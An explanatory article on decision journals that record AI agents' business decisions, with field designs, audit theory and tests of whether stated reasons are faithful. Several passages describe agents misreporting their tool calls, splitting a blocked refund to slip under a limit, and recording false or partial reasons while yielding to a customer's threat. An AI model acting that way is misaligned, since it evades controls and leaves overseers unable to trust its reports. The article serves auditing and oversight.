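# Decision journals for automated business decisions and how operators use them

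## What is a decision journal for automated business decisions?

A decision journal is a structured record of the decisions that an AI agent makes on behalf of a firm. Each decision has its own entry, which contains the agent's stated reason and confidence, the evidence it used and, once known, the outcome. The operator, the person or team responsible for running and supervising the agent, keeps the journal and can query it like any other database.

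An agent in this sense is a program that takes actions. It usually runs on a language model and acts by making tool calls. Shaw (2026) explains in *No Decision Without a Record* that each call names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and gives it arguments. A program that calls the payment system and moves the money is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a refund letter for a clerk to send is not.

In a fictional example with invented figures, a firm sells subscription software to small businesses. Its agent makes 2,000 refund decisions a month, each with four options: refund the customer in full, refund them in part, refuse, or escalate the request to a human colleague. The agent also makes 8,000 decisions a month about whether to email a prospect, meaning a person or business that has not bought anything yet. Often the right choice is not to send an email, and that counts as a decision too.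 The mail server has no record of an email the agent chose not to send, so nobody can later review whether that choice was sensible unless the journal has an entry for it.

One decision can involve several tool calls. Before settling a refund, the agent may look up the order, the payment and the refund policy, and one entry covers all of it. The seller still accumulates 10,000 entries a month. At a minute each, reading them would take about 167 hours, roughly one employee's working month. The entries need a fixed structure because the operator will read a few and query the rest.

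### Journals that people keep

People kept decision journals before software made business decisions. The Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* quotes the management writer Peter Drucker as saying that Jesuit priests and Calvinist pastors wrote down what they expected from any important decision and compared it with the results nine months later. Drucker did the same for fifty years, mainly to find out what he was good at.

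Investors keep such journals for a somewhat different reason. In *Michael Mauboussin*, an article on the decision-making website Farnam Street, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin recalls asking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what would most improve an investor's performance. Kahneman told him to buy a cheap notebook and, at every consequential decision, write down what he expected to happen and why. The site's template, *Decision Journal*, adds the alternatives the writer rejected and a probability for each outcome, all written on paper before the writer acts.

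A decision journal guards against hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines this as people's tendency to think an outcome was easier to predict than it really was once they know what happened. In one of its examples, a manager hires someone with solid credentials and good references, but the employee performs poorly. Senior management then reviews the hiring decision, finds several "warning signs", and marks the manager down. Anyone who reviews a refund after learning that the customer was a fraudster is in the same position as senior management.

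Writing down decisions helps a good deal against misremembering, because a dated entry shows what the writer thought at the time. Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked 411 American investors to recall their two most consequential investments of the year and then look them up. For the second of the two, investors remembered an average return of 40.6%, but their statements showed 33.5%. In a later experiment with 366 investors, those who first looked up their past returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, compared with 9.2 points in the control group. These investors consulted brokerage statements, not notes of their own reasoning, so the experiment supports tracking outcomes more directly than writing down reasons.

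A record does less to counter the feeling that the outcome was bound to happen. Roese and Vohs find one remedy consistently effective, which is having people explain how a different outcome could have happened. A reviewer still has to do this even with a perfect journal entry.

### From the notebook to the agent

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) applies the term to software. Under its framework, firms give agents more autonomy in stages and keep "decision journals" that hold the context in which the agent ran, its reasoning traces, the policy conditions, the input sources and the resulting actions. Human approvals and overrides are also recorded. A second record, the activity journal, is closer to a running log and covers tool use, intermediate outputs and changes of state.

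Cheng and colleagues illustrate the framework with an example agent that reads incoming customer email, retrieves internal information, drafts replies and coordinates follow-up. A human must approve risky actions before the agent takes them. They state that they have not validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives, so their paper offers a design and a vocabulary but no evidence that firms with decision journals make fewer bad decisions.

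Their list also leaves out the writer's confidence and the eventual outcome, two things that made the notebook useful. Without them, the software seller could explain a refund but could not check whether the agent's stated confidence predicts how its decisions turn out. Other designs, sometimes under other names, record some of this information. For instance, the FSI-AgentGov project's *Template* for a decision log has fields for a confidence band and for whether a human must review the decision.

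Drucker kept his journal to learn from it himself, but an agent's entries are for other people, and the agent does not improve until the operator changes its instructions, its tools or the policy it follows. An agent has no reputation to protect, but hindsight can still distort its explanations. If someone asks a language model in June why it refunded a customer in March, it will compose an explanation from whatever information it has by then, which may include the news that the customer was a fraudster. An entry written in March cannot draw on that news, though it may still be a poor account of why the agent acted.

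### One refund in four records

Firms that run agents already keep several kinds of record, so an operator may reasonably ask why they need another. Suppose a customer of the software seller asks for a refund on a $240 annual plan nineteen days after it renewed. The seller's policy allows refunds for fourteen days after a renewal, or later if a fault kept the customer from using the product. The agent refunds the full amount.

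| Record | What it holds | What a reader can learn about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Security log | Log-ins, permissions, results of access checks | Whether the agent had permission to issue it, and on whose authority |
| Saved state | A snapshot of the agent's messages, variables and tool results partway through a run | Where the agent had got to if the server crashed, so that it can pick up from there |
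| Trace | Model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and timings | Which steps came before the refund, in what order, and which of them failed |
| Decision journal | The decision with its stated reason, confidence, evidence and later outcome | Why, by its own account, the agent paid on day nineteen, and whether that proved right |

Security logs vary widely in depth. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes a lowest tier in which a firm keeps only basic logs of infrastructure events and a written justification for keeping so little. It recommends that tier for low-stakes uses with human oversight, and for cases where the danger of leaking data outweighs the benefit of an audit. The system Shaw tested is at the most detailed end of the range, with a separate service that checks every tool call against the firm's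 policy and records the call's input, each rule's result and the policy version.

Shaw calls each of these results a decision, which can be confusing because the service decides only whether the agent may issue the refund. The agent has already chosen to issue it, and the log doesn't have to record why. When Shaw deliberately broke parts of the system, 287 requests left a record but got no answer, so an auditor who finds "allowed" in such a log cannot conclude that the refund was paid.

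The line between a journal and a trace is harder to draw, because the agent's reason is often already in the trace, in the model's text output. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, concede this, and also that an engineer can get partway to a journal by adding labels to a trace. They base their case for a separate record on an agent at Oracle that investigates database faults. The agent checks a network component in one run because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, and checks the same component in another because it spotted a code in the error message. The two runs have identical tool calls and saved state, and differ only in the agent's intent.

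The same can happen with the refund. In one run, the agent looks up the account, sees that an outage locked the customer out for a week, and applies the exception for faults. In another, it miscounts the days and concludes that the customer is inside the fourteen-day limit. Both traces contain the same look-ups and the same 240-dollar payment. Only the second run needs attention, because it reveals an error that will recur, but an operator who counts payments can't tell the two runs apart.

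Vispute and Kadam think an operator could extract the reasons from the traces afterwards, but not reliably. The model may not have given a reason, or may have made one up after the fact, and the wording will vary from run to run, which makes the reasons hard to count. They compare relying on traces to keeping customers' addresses in free-text notes instead of in columns for street, city and postcode. A journal avoids the extraction step by requiring the agent to state its reason in a fixed form when it decides.

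A decision journal requires the agent to produce extra output at every decision, and the quality of that output depends on how well somebody wrote the instructions. The recorded reason is also still the agent's own report, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, class as "a claim to test, not a record". Vispute and Kadam reply that medical case notes and legal opinions are self-reports too, and that both professions rely on them for audit and for improving their work. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a doctor can be cross-examined about her notes and held to them. Vispute and Kadam had not yet published their planned evaluation, so the claim that a journal is better than a well-labelled trace rests for now on an argument about design. They argue that a firm running agents in production benefits from keeping all four kinds of record.

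### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that firms tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a firm has reached it when an auditor can tell whether the system followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system has auditability when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to determine this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

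A decision journal is a tool for auditability. Keeping one doesn't make anyone accountable, and a badly designed one may not even make an audit possible. Suppose the software seller requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above 200 dollars, but its journal entries have no field for approvals. An auditor then cannot tell from the journal whether the 240-dollar refund broke the rule. Nian and colleagues treat this as a third verdict, "undecidable", alongside compliance and violation. They prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from every relevant record, no number of further records can settle whether the policy was followed. A log can fail in a similar way when it records an action without its details, such as a database query without its arguments.

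Nian and colleagues mainly claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from the definitions. Their view that most agent systems now in use fall short needs evidence, and they cite a scan of six prominent open-source projects that produced 617 security findings. Insecure software is a poor basis for trustworthy records, but they acknowledge that the scan did not measure auditability directly.

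An operator can check its own agent's records more directly with a test that Ren and colleagues propose. The operator picks one decision and tries to reconstruct it from the records alone, including the inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. In their survey of agents that trade in financial markets, Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed for such a reconstruction.

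### Who uses the journal

The operator uses the journal more than anyone else but cares least about any single entry. Operators usually ask about whole groups of decisions, such as how many refunds after day fourteen were attributed to a fault, or how often a human reviewer disagreed when the agent stated low confidence.

A compliance officer, who checks that the firm follows the law and its own rules, starts with a rule and looks for decisions that broke it. At the software seller, these might be decisions to email prospects who had asked the firm to stop writing.

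Support staff need to find one entry quickly while a customer waits on the phone to hear why the agent refused her refund. They are also the people most likely to read the agent's stated reason aloud as if it were the firm's considered position. Someone should tell them that the reason is the agent's own account and may be wrong.

The outside auditor has the least reason to trust the journal, because the firm being audited wrote it. Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as auditors do. They rank an agent's own reasoning and confidence lowest, equal to what a company's management tells its auditors. The firm's internal records rank higher, and confirmation from outside the firm ranks highest. For the 240-dollar refund, that confirmation would be the payment provider's statement.

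## What should each entry record?

Support staff, compliance officers and auditors use the same entry to answer different questions, and they can do so only if it has fields for the information they need. The simplest way to design an entry is to list their questions and then choose the fields needed to answer them.

### From questions to fields

Each entry needs version numbers for the agent's configuration, the language model, the prompt (the model's written instructions) and the refund policy, so that if refunds double in April, the operator can see what changed. The date alone doesn't reliably identify the versions, because firms often run an old and a new version side by side while testing the new one.

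A compliance officer will ask who authorized the agent to pay. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) includes the whole chain of delegation in every record, from the person who first granted the authority to the agent that used it. At the software seller, the chain is short. The head of support lets the agent refund up to 200 dollars alone, and a supervisor must approve anything larger.

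When a supervisor approves a refund, the entry must tie the approval to that particular refund. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in a chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, naming the recipient and the attachment. The server had issued none, so the email broke the policy even though the agent's log contained a confirmation. Similarly, an entry that reads "approved: yes" doesn't show that the supervisor approved this refund. The entry should record the approver, the amount, the account and the time, copied from the system in which the supervisor gave the approval.

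Each entry needs a short summary of the request and a pointer to the original message. The person who made the request may not be the person the decision affects. For example, a bookkeeper may write in about her employer's account, and a prospective customer has usually requested nothing. A proposal on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) site adds a separate field for the party a decision concerns. The IETF sets technical standards for the internet, and anyone may submit a proposal like this one, called an Internet-Draft.

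The entry should list only the evidence the agent retrieved. Vispute and Kadam record the identifiers of the passages that reached the model and leave out documents it could have searched but didn't. If the agent refuses a refund without opening the outage log, an entry that listed every available source would make the refusal look better informed than it was.

The entry also needs to record which options the agent rejected and why, because a reviewer who disagrees with a full refund will ask whether the agent considered a partial one. In Vispute and Kadam's design, each rejected explanation of a database fault points to the step that ruled it out. In their example, the agent looks up a network name, gets three addresses back, and records that all three are responding. It then cites this step to rule out a network fault. But a name look-up returns addresses without contacting them, so the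 step can't support that conclusion. The pointer lets a reader find the step, and the reader can notice the error only because the record has the tool's output next to the agent's interpretation.

The action field must hold the exact arguments of the tool call, such as which payment, how much and in what currency. The software that carries out the call should fill this in, because agents misreport their own calls. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Payments also need an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries a call, which *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) calls an idempotency key. The payment provider uses it to recognise the retry as a duplicate and pays only once.

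The rationale works best as a reason code from a fixed list, which operators can count, and a sentence or two of text for people who open a single entry. Confidence can be a probability or a band such as "high", as long as the operator has written down what each band means.

Review and outcome need separate fields, because a supervisor may approve a refund that is later found to be fraudulent. Outcomes arrive weeks after the decision. Tallam never alters a finished record and adds each correction as a new record that refers to the old one. The same method suits outcomes, because the original entry still shows what information the agent had when it made the decision. The outcome field also needs an "unknown" value. If a customer leaves without complaint after a refusal, the firm has no evidence of whether the decision was right, and a query should not count it as a success.

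### Three published designs

The FSI-AgentGov project's template, *Decision Log Schema (Reasoning + Confidence)*, is a list of fields with fixed values. Vispute and Kadam's Agent Execution Record records an agent's reasoning step by step. FINOS defines four tiers of record-keeping, from almost nothing to a full audit trail, and leaves the exact fields to the firm. These three cover the fields above very unevenly.

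| Field | FSI-AgentGov schema | Vispute and Kadam | FINOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent compulsory; model and prompt rules optional | Agent, model and prompt | Prompts, from Tier 1 |
| Authority | User's role only | Full delegation chain | Human approvals, in guidance for Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Evidence | Identifiers of sources used | Identifiers of passages retrieved | Data sources, from Tier 1 |
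| Rejected options | None | Each with a reason and a step | Tier 2, where feasible |
| Tool calls | Optional: name, target, result | Input and output of each call | From Tier 1 |
| Reason | None | Intent, observation and inference at each step | Tier 2, before the tool call |
| Confidence | High, medium or low | A score | Tier 2, where feasible |
| Human review | Whether required, and the result | None | Guidance for Tiers 2 and 3 |
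| Later outcome | None | None | Guidance for Tiers 2 and 3 |

The FSI-AgentGov schema's basic list has 26 fields, 22 of them compulsory. The schema's strength is that an operator can count almost everything it records. A decision is one of five types (inform, recommend, execute, block or escalate), and codes give the source of any uncertainty, such as missing data or conflicting sources. Exception flags mark events such as an agent drifting outside its scope. The confidence band also controls what happens next. In the strictest of the schema's three zones, an agent may act on its own only if its confidence is high and a separate list of permissions allows the action, and low-confidence cases go to a person.

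The schema has "Reasoning" in its title but no field for the agent's reason. Its optional field for tool calls holds names, targets and results, so an entry could record a refund without the amount. The sample entry marks the action as not attempted but the result as "Allowed", so anyone counting allowed actions would include one that never took place.

The Agent Execution Record consists of five files. The first, an envelope, holds the trigger, versions, authority and retrieved passages. The second holds the agent's plans, numbered so that a revised plan points to the finding that prompted the revision. The third holds the steps, each with an intent, an observation and an inference. For a refund, the intent might be to check whether an outage affected the account, the observation that the outage locked the customer out for a week, and the inference that the exception for faults applies.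 The fourth file holds the verdict, its evidence and the rejected alternatives, and the fifth holds duration and cost.

This much detail suits an investigation that changes direction halfway. A refund agent makes the same three look-ups nearly every time, so numbered plans would add little. The record also has no place for the human reviewer's decision or the outcome, although Vispute and Kadam intend to compare the agent's confidence with experts' verdicts.

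FINOS's Tier 0 is a near-empty record for low-stakes uses. At Tier 1, the firm logs inputs, tool calls and decisions in enough detail to reproduce what happened, but not the reasons. Tier 2 adds the reasons, which the agent must write before it calls a tool. Tier 3 adds the full customer and business context and protection against tampering. FINOS recommends Tier 2 for customer-facing decisions and Tier 3 for fully autonomous systems, and an agent that emails prospects without approval fits both categories. FINOS leaves the choice to the firm but requires a written risk analysis for each use. The seller could reasonably choose Tier 2, since its refunds are small and supervisors approve the larger ones.

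Some model providers hide part of the model's reasoning from their customers, and FINOS warns that a firm using such a model cannot fully reach Tier 3. The firm can still ask the agent to state a reason, which is all that most journals contain.

A sensible entry for the seller combines fixed values from the FSI-AgentGov schema, retrieved evidence and rejected options from Vispute and Kadam, and the FINOS rule that the reason comes before the action. The seller has to add its own outcome field.

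### Why the agent should state its reason before acting

Vispute and Kadam generalize from their case of identical runs with different intents, arguing that unless an agent records its reasons as it works, nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the saved state in a form that is comparable across runs. They add that a tool's result doesn't include the agent's interpretation of it, and that the agent's next plan may not appear in its text.

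Vispute and Kadam's proposition is weaker than it looks because they define the saved state to include the full message history. If the agent wrote down different intents in the two runs, the saved states differ, and an engineer could extract the intents with some errors. If it wrote down neither intent, no extraction can succeed, but this shows only that somebody has to ask for a reason. That leaves the practical claim that extraction is too unreliable.

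An operator can test whether recording reason codes adds information beyond what is already in its agent's traces. It takes 200 refunds with recorded codes, removes the codes from the traces, and has a second model assign codes from the same list. If the two sets of codes almost always match, recording them adds little for this agent. A match would show only that the agent's stated reasons can be inferred from the traces, and those reasons might still be wrong.

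Asking for a reason in advance does not guarantee a true one, because a model can rationalise before an action as well as after it. But if each entry must include the policy clause the agent applied and the number of days it counted, operators can catch some errors without trusting the agent's explanation. For example, an agent that miscounted might cite the fourteen-day refund limit and record thirteen days when the order system shows nineteen. A query comparing the two day counts will find every refund with this fault. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) also argues for backing a stated rationale with checks that a program can repeat, such as whether a limit on a tool call held.

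Order also matters because an agent that writes its reason before the tool call hasn't seen the result and so cannot fit the reason to it. The reason also becomes part of the text from which the model produces the call, although that does not prove that the reason drove the decision.

### How one missing field can block a whole class of checks

A field that seems minor when someone designs the entry can turn out to be the one that several rules depend on. Nian and colleagues prove their result on missing fields for rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be the fields preserved about each step that bears on it. The rule is decidable only if

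F ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ

Together, the records must contain every field in F. Later analysis cannot recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no other trace.

Suppose the seller's email entries record the agent, the tool, the time and the result of the policy check, but not the recipient. The firm has ten rules for emails, and four depend on the recipient: no emails to anyone who has opted out, at most two a month to the same person, none to existing customers, and none to competitors. The operator can't check these four rules for any of the month's emails. Nian and colleagues measure checkability as the share of rules that can be checked from the record, which here falls from 100% to 60%.

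Even experienced designers can omit details that an entry should record. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft, reproduces another draft's list of seven minimum items for each audit event, including the agent's identity, the tool, the action requested and the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that the list omits the arguments that determine what the action does, such as an email's recipient.

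Nian and colleagues say their result is not deep, and the proof is slightly too strict because it treats every field that a rule mentions as necessary in every case. If the seller requires approval only above 200 dollars, an entry with no approval field can still show whether a 40-dollar refund followed the rule. A missing field matters only where it could change that answer, though for this rule those cases are the large refunds an auditor cares about most.

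Missing records are also less of a problem for someone looking for violations than for someone trying to prove compliance. Zhao and colleagues explain that one authenticated violation disproves the claim that every email in March followed the policy, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm needs evidence that it captured every email and that each one complied.

Nobody can fill in a missing field later, so the operator should write out its rules before finalizing the entry's design and check that the entry has the fields each rule needs. When the rules change, the entry has to change too. Vispute and Kadam add new fields but never remove old ones, so that queries on last year's entries still work. The operator should also record when each field came into use. Otherwise, an empty approval field from before that date will look like a missing approval.

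### Refusals, blocked attempts and decisions not to act

Most logging software writes a record when something happens. In *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, Bradley B (2026) points out that these logs therefore have no record of a permission that nobody used. The draft, an individual submission to the IETF that is still in progress, proposes recording each decision, whether or not an action follows, and giving refusals the same signed records as approvals. Bradley B claims that firms rarely keep records of refusals and need them more often than any other record, but gives no figures.

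B discusses decisions made by a control point that allows or denies an agent's requests, but the argument also applies to the choices that the seller's agent makes itself. If the agent emails 3,000 of the 8,000 prospects it considers in a month, the operator needs entries for the other 5,000 to find out whether the agent is passing over a whole group of promising prospects. An entry for a decision not to email needs the same fields as any other, with "send" among the rejected options.

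The journal should record blocked attempts because they help explain what the agent does next. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets human approval. If the record has only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent properly corrected it or tried to get round the policy. Similarly, the seller's agent might try to refund 240 dollars, hit the 200-dollar limit, and then issue two refunds of 120 dollars. Each refund is within the limit, so a reader can see what happened only if the journal has an entry for the blocked attempt, linked to the two refunds.

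Sometimes an agent stops because it lacks something it needs, such as an order number. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that from outside, a deliberate pause looks the same as a crash. Its minimum record of a pause includes the time, the tool the agent could not use, the unmet condition, the user's message, what the agent did to recover and whether that worked.

If the journal records only finished refunds, it omits pending ones, such as a request that has sat in the supervisor's queue for three weeks. B's rule is to write a record whenever a decision enters a state that someone may later need to know about, so the seller would record "awaiting approval" as soon as the wait begins. As B acknowledges, the record doesn't prove that anyone is working on the request, but it lets a query find all requests that have waited more than two days.

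The operator can then match decisions against actions. *Cedulon Decision Profile* (2026), another Internet-Draft, requires each permission to correspond to exactly one effect and each refusal to none. This lets the operator find approved refunds that were never paid and refused refunds that were paid anyway.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for identifiable records of cases that should have gone to a person but did not. An agent that missed the need to escalate can't write that record, so a reviewer has to add it. Cases the agent never considered, such as an overlooked prospect, have no entry either. To find them, the operator must compare the journal with a list of the cases the agent was supposed to decide, such as the refund inbox. Tallam therefore insists that records distinguish "this record is missing" from "no action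 occurred here".

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose the stricter rule that no lasting change may happen without a record. If the seller applied this rule, the payment system would reject any refund that had no journal entry. That would prevent unrecorded payments, but it would also halt refunds whenever the journal was down. It would not prevent unrecorded refusals, because a refusal changes nothing in the payment system. Chang and Chang present a design and report no tests of it in use.

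### One complete refund entry

The entry below covers the $240 refund on day nineteen, in the version where the agent correctly applies the exception for faults. All details are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | D-0312, 23 March 2026, 11:04 |
| Versions | Agent 3.2; model build 0219; prompt 17; refund policy 5 |
| Authority | Head of support; up to $200 alone, supervisor's approval above that |
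| Decision concerns | Account C-4471; request from the account's bookkeeper |
| Request | Full refund of annual plan (message M-9823) |
| Evidence retrieved | Order O-771: $240, renewed 4 March. Incident I-58: account locked out 9–15 March. Policy clauses 2 and 3 |
| Options rejected | Refuse: clause 3 applies. Partial refund: clause 3 provides for a full one. Escalate: evidence complete |
| Decision | Refund in full |
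| Reason | Code: fault exception. Days counted: 19. "Past the 14-day limit in clause 2, but incident I-58 blocked use for seven days." |
| Confidence | 0.92; no uncertainty codes |
| Approval | Supervisor S-12 approved $240 to C-4471 at 11:20 |
| Action | Refund of payment P-3308, 240.00 USD, key D-0312-R. First call timed out at 11:21; retry succeeded at 11:22 |
| Outcome | Added 24 April: provider's statement has one payment of $240; engineers confirmed the lock-out. Verdict: right |

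The agent supplies the request summary, the rejected options, the decision, the reason and the confidence. Other software fills in the remaining fields, except the supervisor's approval and the reviewer's verdict in April. A reader can therefore check much of the agent's account against records it did not write. For instance, the count of nineteen days matches the renewal date in the order system.

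The two calls share a key, so the retry did not pay the customer twice, and the provider's statement confirms this. The approval includes the amount and the account, which is enough to determine whether the refund broke the 200-dollar rule. The seller counts a decision as right if the facts known a month later still support it under the policy in force at the time. A generous refund could therefore count as wrong even if it kept a valuable customer.

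### Cost, storage and personal data

Storage costs little. Vispute and Kadam's rough estimates for a stylised ten-step investigation are 25 to 130 kilobytes for the record and about 560 kilobytes for saved states, which are larger because each snapshot repeats everything before it. Even at 130 kilobytes per entry, the seller's 10,000 monthly entries would take up 1.3 gigabytes each month, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

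Generating the text costs more, and FINOS warns that detailed reasoning significantly increases the bill. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If each entry takes 300 extra tokens, the seller pays for three million tokens a month, or $30 at an assumed price of $10 per million. An agent that generates an explanation at each of fifty steps would cost far more. FINOS's advice to weigh cost against benefit for each use therefore matters more for long investigations than for refunds.

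Recording entries also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a system which checks each tool call and writes a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Their figure excludes the time the model needs to write out its reason.

Personal data is a more serious problem, especially in free text. A customer might explain that she is closing her business because she has cancer. If the agent repeats this in its rationale, her diagnosis ends up in a database that support staff, compliance officers and auditors can search. The entry needs only a reason code and a pointer to her message, which the firm can store under tighter access controls. The operator should instruct the agent to refer to messages by number and never to paraphrase personal circumstances. The operator should also scan the text field regularly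 for personal data, because agents don't always follow instructions.

The FSI-AgentGov schema also records only a short summary of the request, with as little personal data as possible, and lists sources by identifier without their content. An optional field records what the firm deliberately left out, so that later readers can tell those omissions from oversights.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose storing only a hash of a conversation in the audit record and keeping the conversation elsewhere. A hash is a short code computed from the text. Altered text produces a different code, so anyone with access to the original can check that it matches the record. Once the firm deletes the original, the hash can't show a reviewer what the customer wrote.

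Hashes protect email addresses poorly, because someone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches in the journal. It is safer to compute the hash with a secret key kept outside the journal, or to use an internal customer number. Either way, the same person always has the same code, so the operator can still count how many emails a prospect received and compare recipients with an opt-out list coded in the same way. The four rules that depend on the recipient can therefore be checked without storing addresses in the journal. Rules about an email's content are harder to reconcile with privacy, because checking them requires the text. Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

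## Does the recorded rationale show why the agent decided?

The order system and the incident log bear out the reason in entry D-0312, so the policy allowed the refund. The agent may still have paid it for a different reason. If the bookkeeper had written an angry message, and the agent had decided on a refund first and then picked the clause that fitted, the entry would look the same.

### Plausible and faithful reasons

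A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that if a model's justifications no longer reflect how it makes decisions, they become "a fabricated paper trail".

A recorded reason can be factually wrong and still show why the agent decided. If an agent pays because it miscounted the days, and records the wrong count as its reason, the operator can find the error from the record. A correct reason that didn't influence the decision causes more trouble, because it will pass every check against the order system and the policy while the real cause stays hidden.

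Much of the research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. A journal usually keeps only a reason code and a sentence or two, which the agent may write after pages of such text. That leaves less room to mention everything that mattered, so findings about chains of thought apply only roughly to journal entries.

### Testing one refund

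Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a rationale is faithful, so researchers change something and check whether the decision changes. An operator can run this check, called a counterfactual test, on a single journal entry.

Suppose the seller gives first-time buyers 30 days to ask for a refund and renewing customers 14. A customer asks on day 22 and says she will post a bad review if the seller refuses. The agent refunds her and records "within 30 days" as its reason.

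The operator copies the case into a test system where the refund tool moves no money, and changes the purchase date so that the request arrives on day 41. The new date has to appear in the order record, the payment record and the customer's message, or the agent will be reacting to inconsistent dates. In another version, the operator removes the threat. In a control version, the operator changes only the invoice number, which should not affect the decision.

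Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions against treating a single run as definitive evidence. It also notes that asking a model for an explanation can lower its performance, so the test has to request the rationale in the same words as the live agent's instructions do. Here the operator runs each version 20 times, with invented results:

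| Version | Day of request | Threat of a bad review | Refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | Yes | 20 |
| Control: new invoice number | 22 | Yes | 20 |
| Stated reason removed | 41 | Yes | 17 |
| Threat removed | 22 | No | 20 |
| Both removed | 41 | No | 1 |

The agent should refuse on day 41. It nearly always does when the customer is polite, but it pays 17 times out of 20 when she threatens to post a review. The threat clearly influences the agent, but the recorded reason omits it.

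That still doesn't prove that "within 30 days" was unfaithful in the original case. With the threat gone, the agent pays on day 22 every time, so the date would have been enough by itself, and the threat would almost have been enough too. When each of two causes is sufficient, removing either one changes nothing, so the test cannot determine which produced the refund. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) notes the same difficulty in systems where several rules each block a request. The operator therefore has to remove suspected causes together as well as one at a time.

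The seller benefits more from learning that its agent breaks the 30-day rule for customers who make threats than from knowing the history of one refund. The operator should also read the reasons recorded for the 17 wrong refunds. If they cite the 30-day limit, they are false, and a query that compares dates will catch them. If they cite goodwill towards an unhappy customer, the agent does report the pressure when it has no policy clause to cite.

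### What researchers have found

Researchers have mostly run such tests on quiz questions, opinions, games and medical records. Two recent test sets use refund handling or customer support, but they measure other things. *trajectory-judge* (2026) measures how well language models judge an agent's whole run against rules such as looking up the order first. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks whether a support agent gives customers false information about what the firm owes them.

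In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used a method that later studies followed. They added a biased hint to the user's message and checked whether the model mentioned the hint when its answer changed. They showed that a model's reasoning can omit an influence that changed its answer.

An agent gets much of its information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to account for this. They gave 15 models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted a hint about the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some hints stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history.

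Answers followed the hinted preference about half the time. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it less often when the hint came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues combine the two rates into the share of all answers that follow the hint without a record of the decision:

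unrecorded influence = share that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that record it)

If an agent follows a hint in 50% of cases and records the hint's influence in 40% of those, the influence goes unrecorded in 30% of all cases (0.5 × 0.6). Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in this unrecorded share between hints from tools and hints in user messages in seven of the 15 models. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed partly because unrecorded influence from user messages became more common. Telling models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

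The seller's agent could pick up a hint in the same way from a note in the customer database, such as "knows our chief executive". A model is more likely to try to please the user when answering opinion questions than when applying a refund policy, so the seller should not expect the same rates. Another language model judged whether each piece of reasoning recorded the decision, and a second judge largely but not always agreed with it.

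In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) edited an agent's reasoning without changing its input. The agent, running on GPT-4o, answered questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh inverted the first step of its reasoning, let it continue from there, and had another model score the similarity *S* between the old and new answers. The faithfulness score is 1 − *S*, so an unchanged answer scores zero. Answers barely changed in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. The overall figure of 77% comes from thirty audited pieces of reasoning, although the paper describes a set of 500 questions.

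Khanzadeh concludes that much of the agent's reasoning is theatre. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause climate change and still gave almost its original answer. But Khanzadeh grants that agents often notice the contradiction in a later step and correct it, as a sensible person would. The experiment shows that the agent didn't need a true starting point to answer a question it already knew the answer to. It cannot have memorised a customer's purchase date, so refund decisions are probably more like the mathematics questions.

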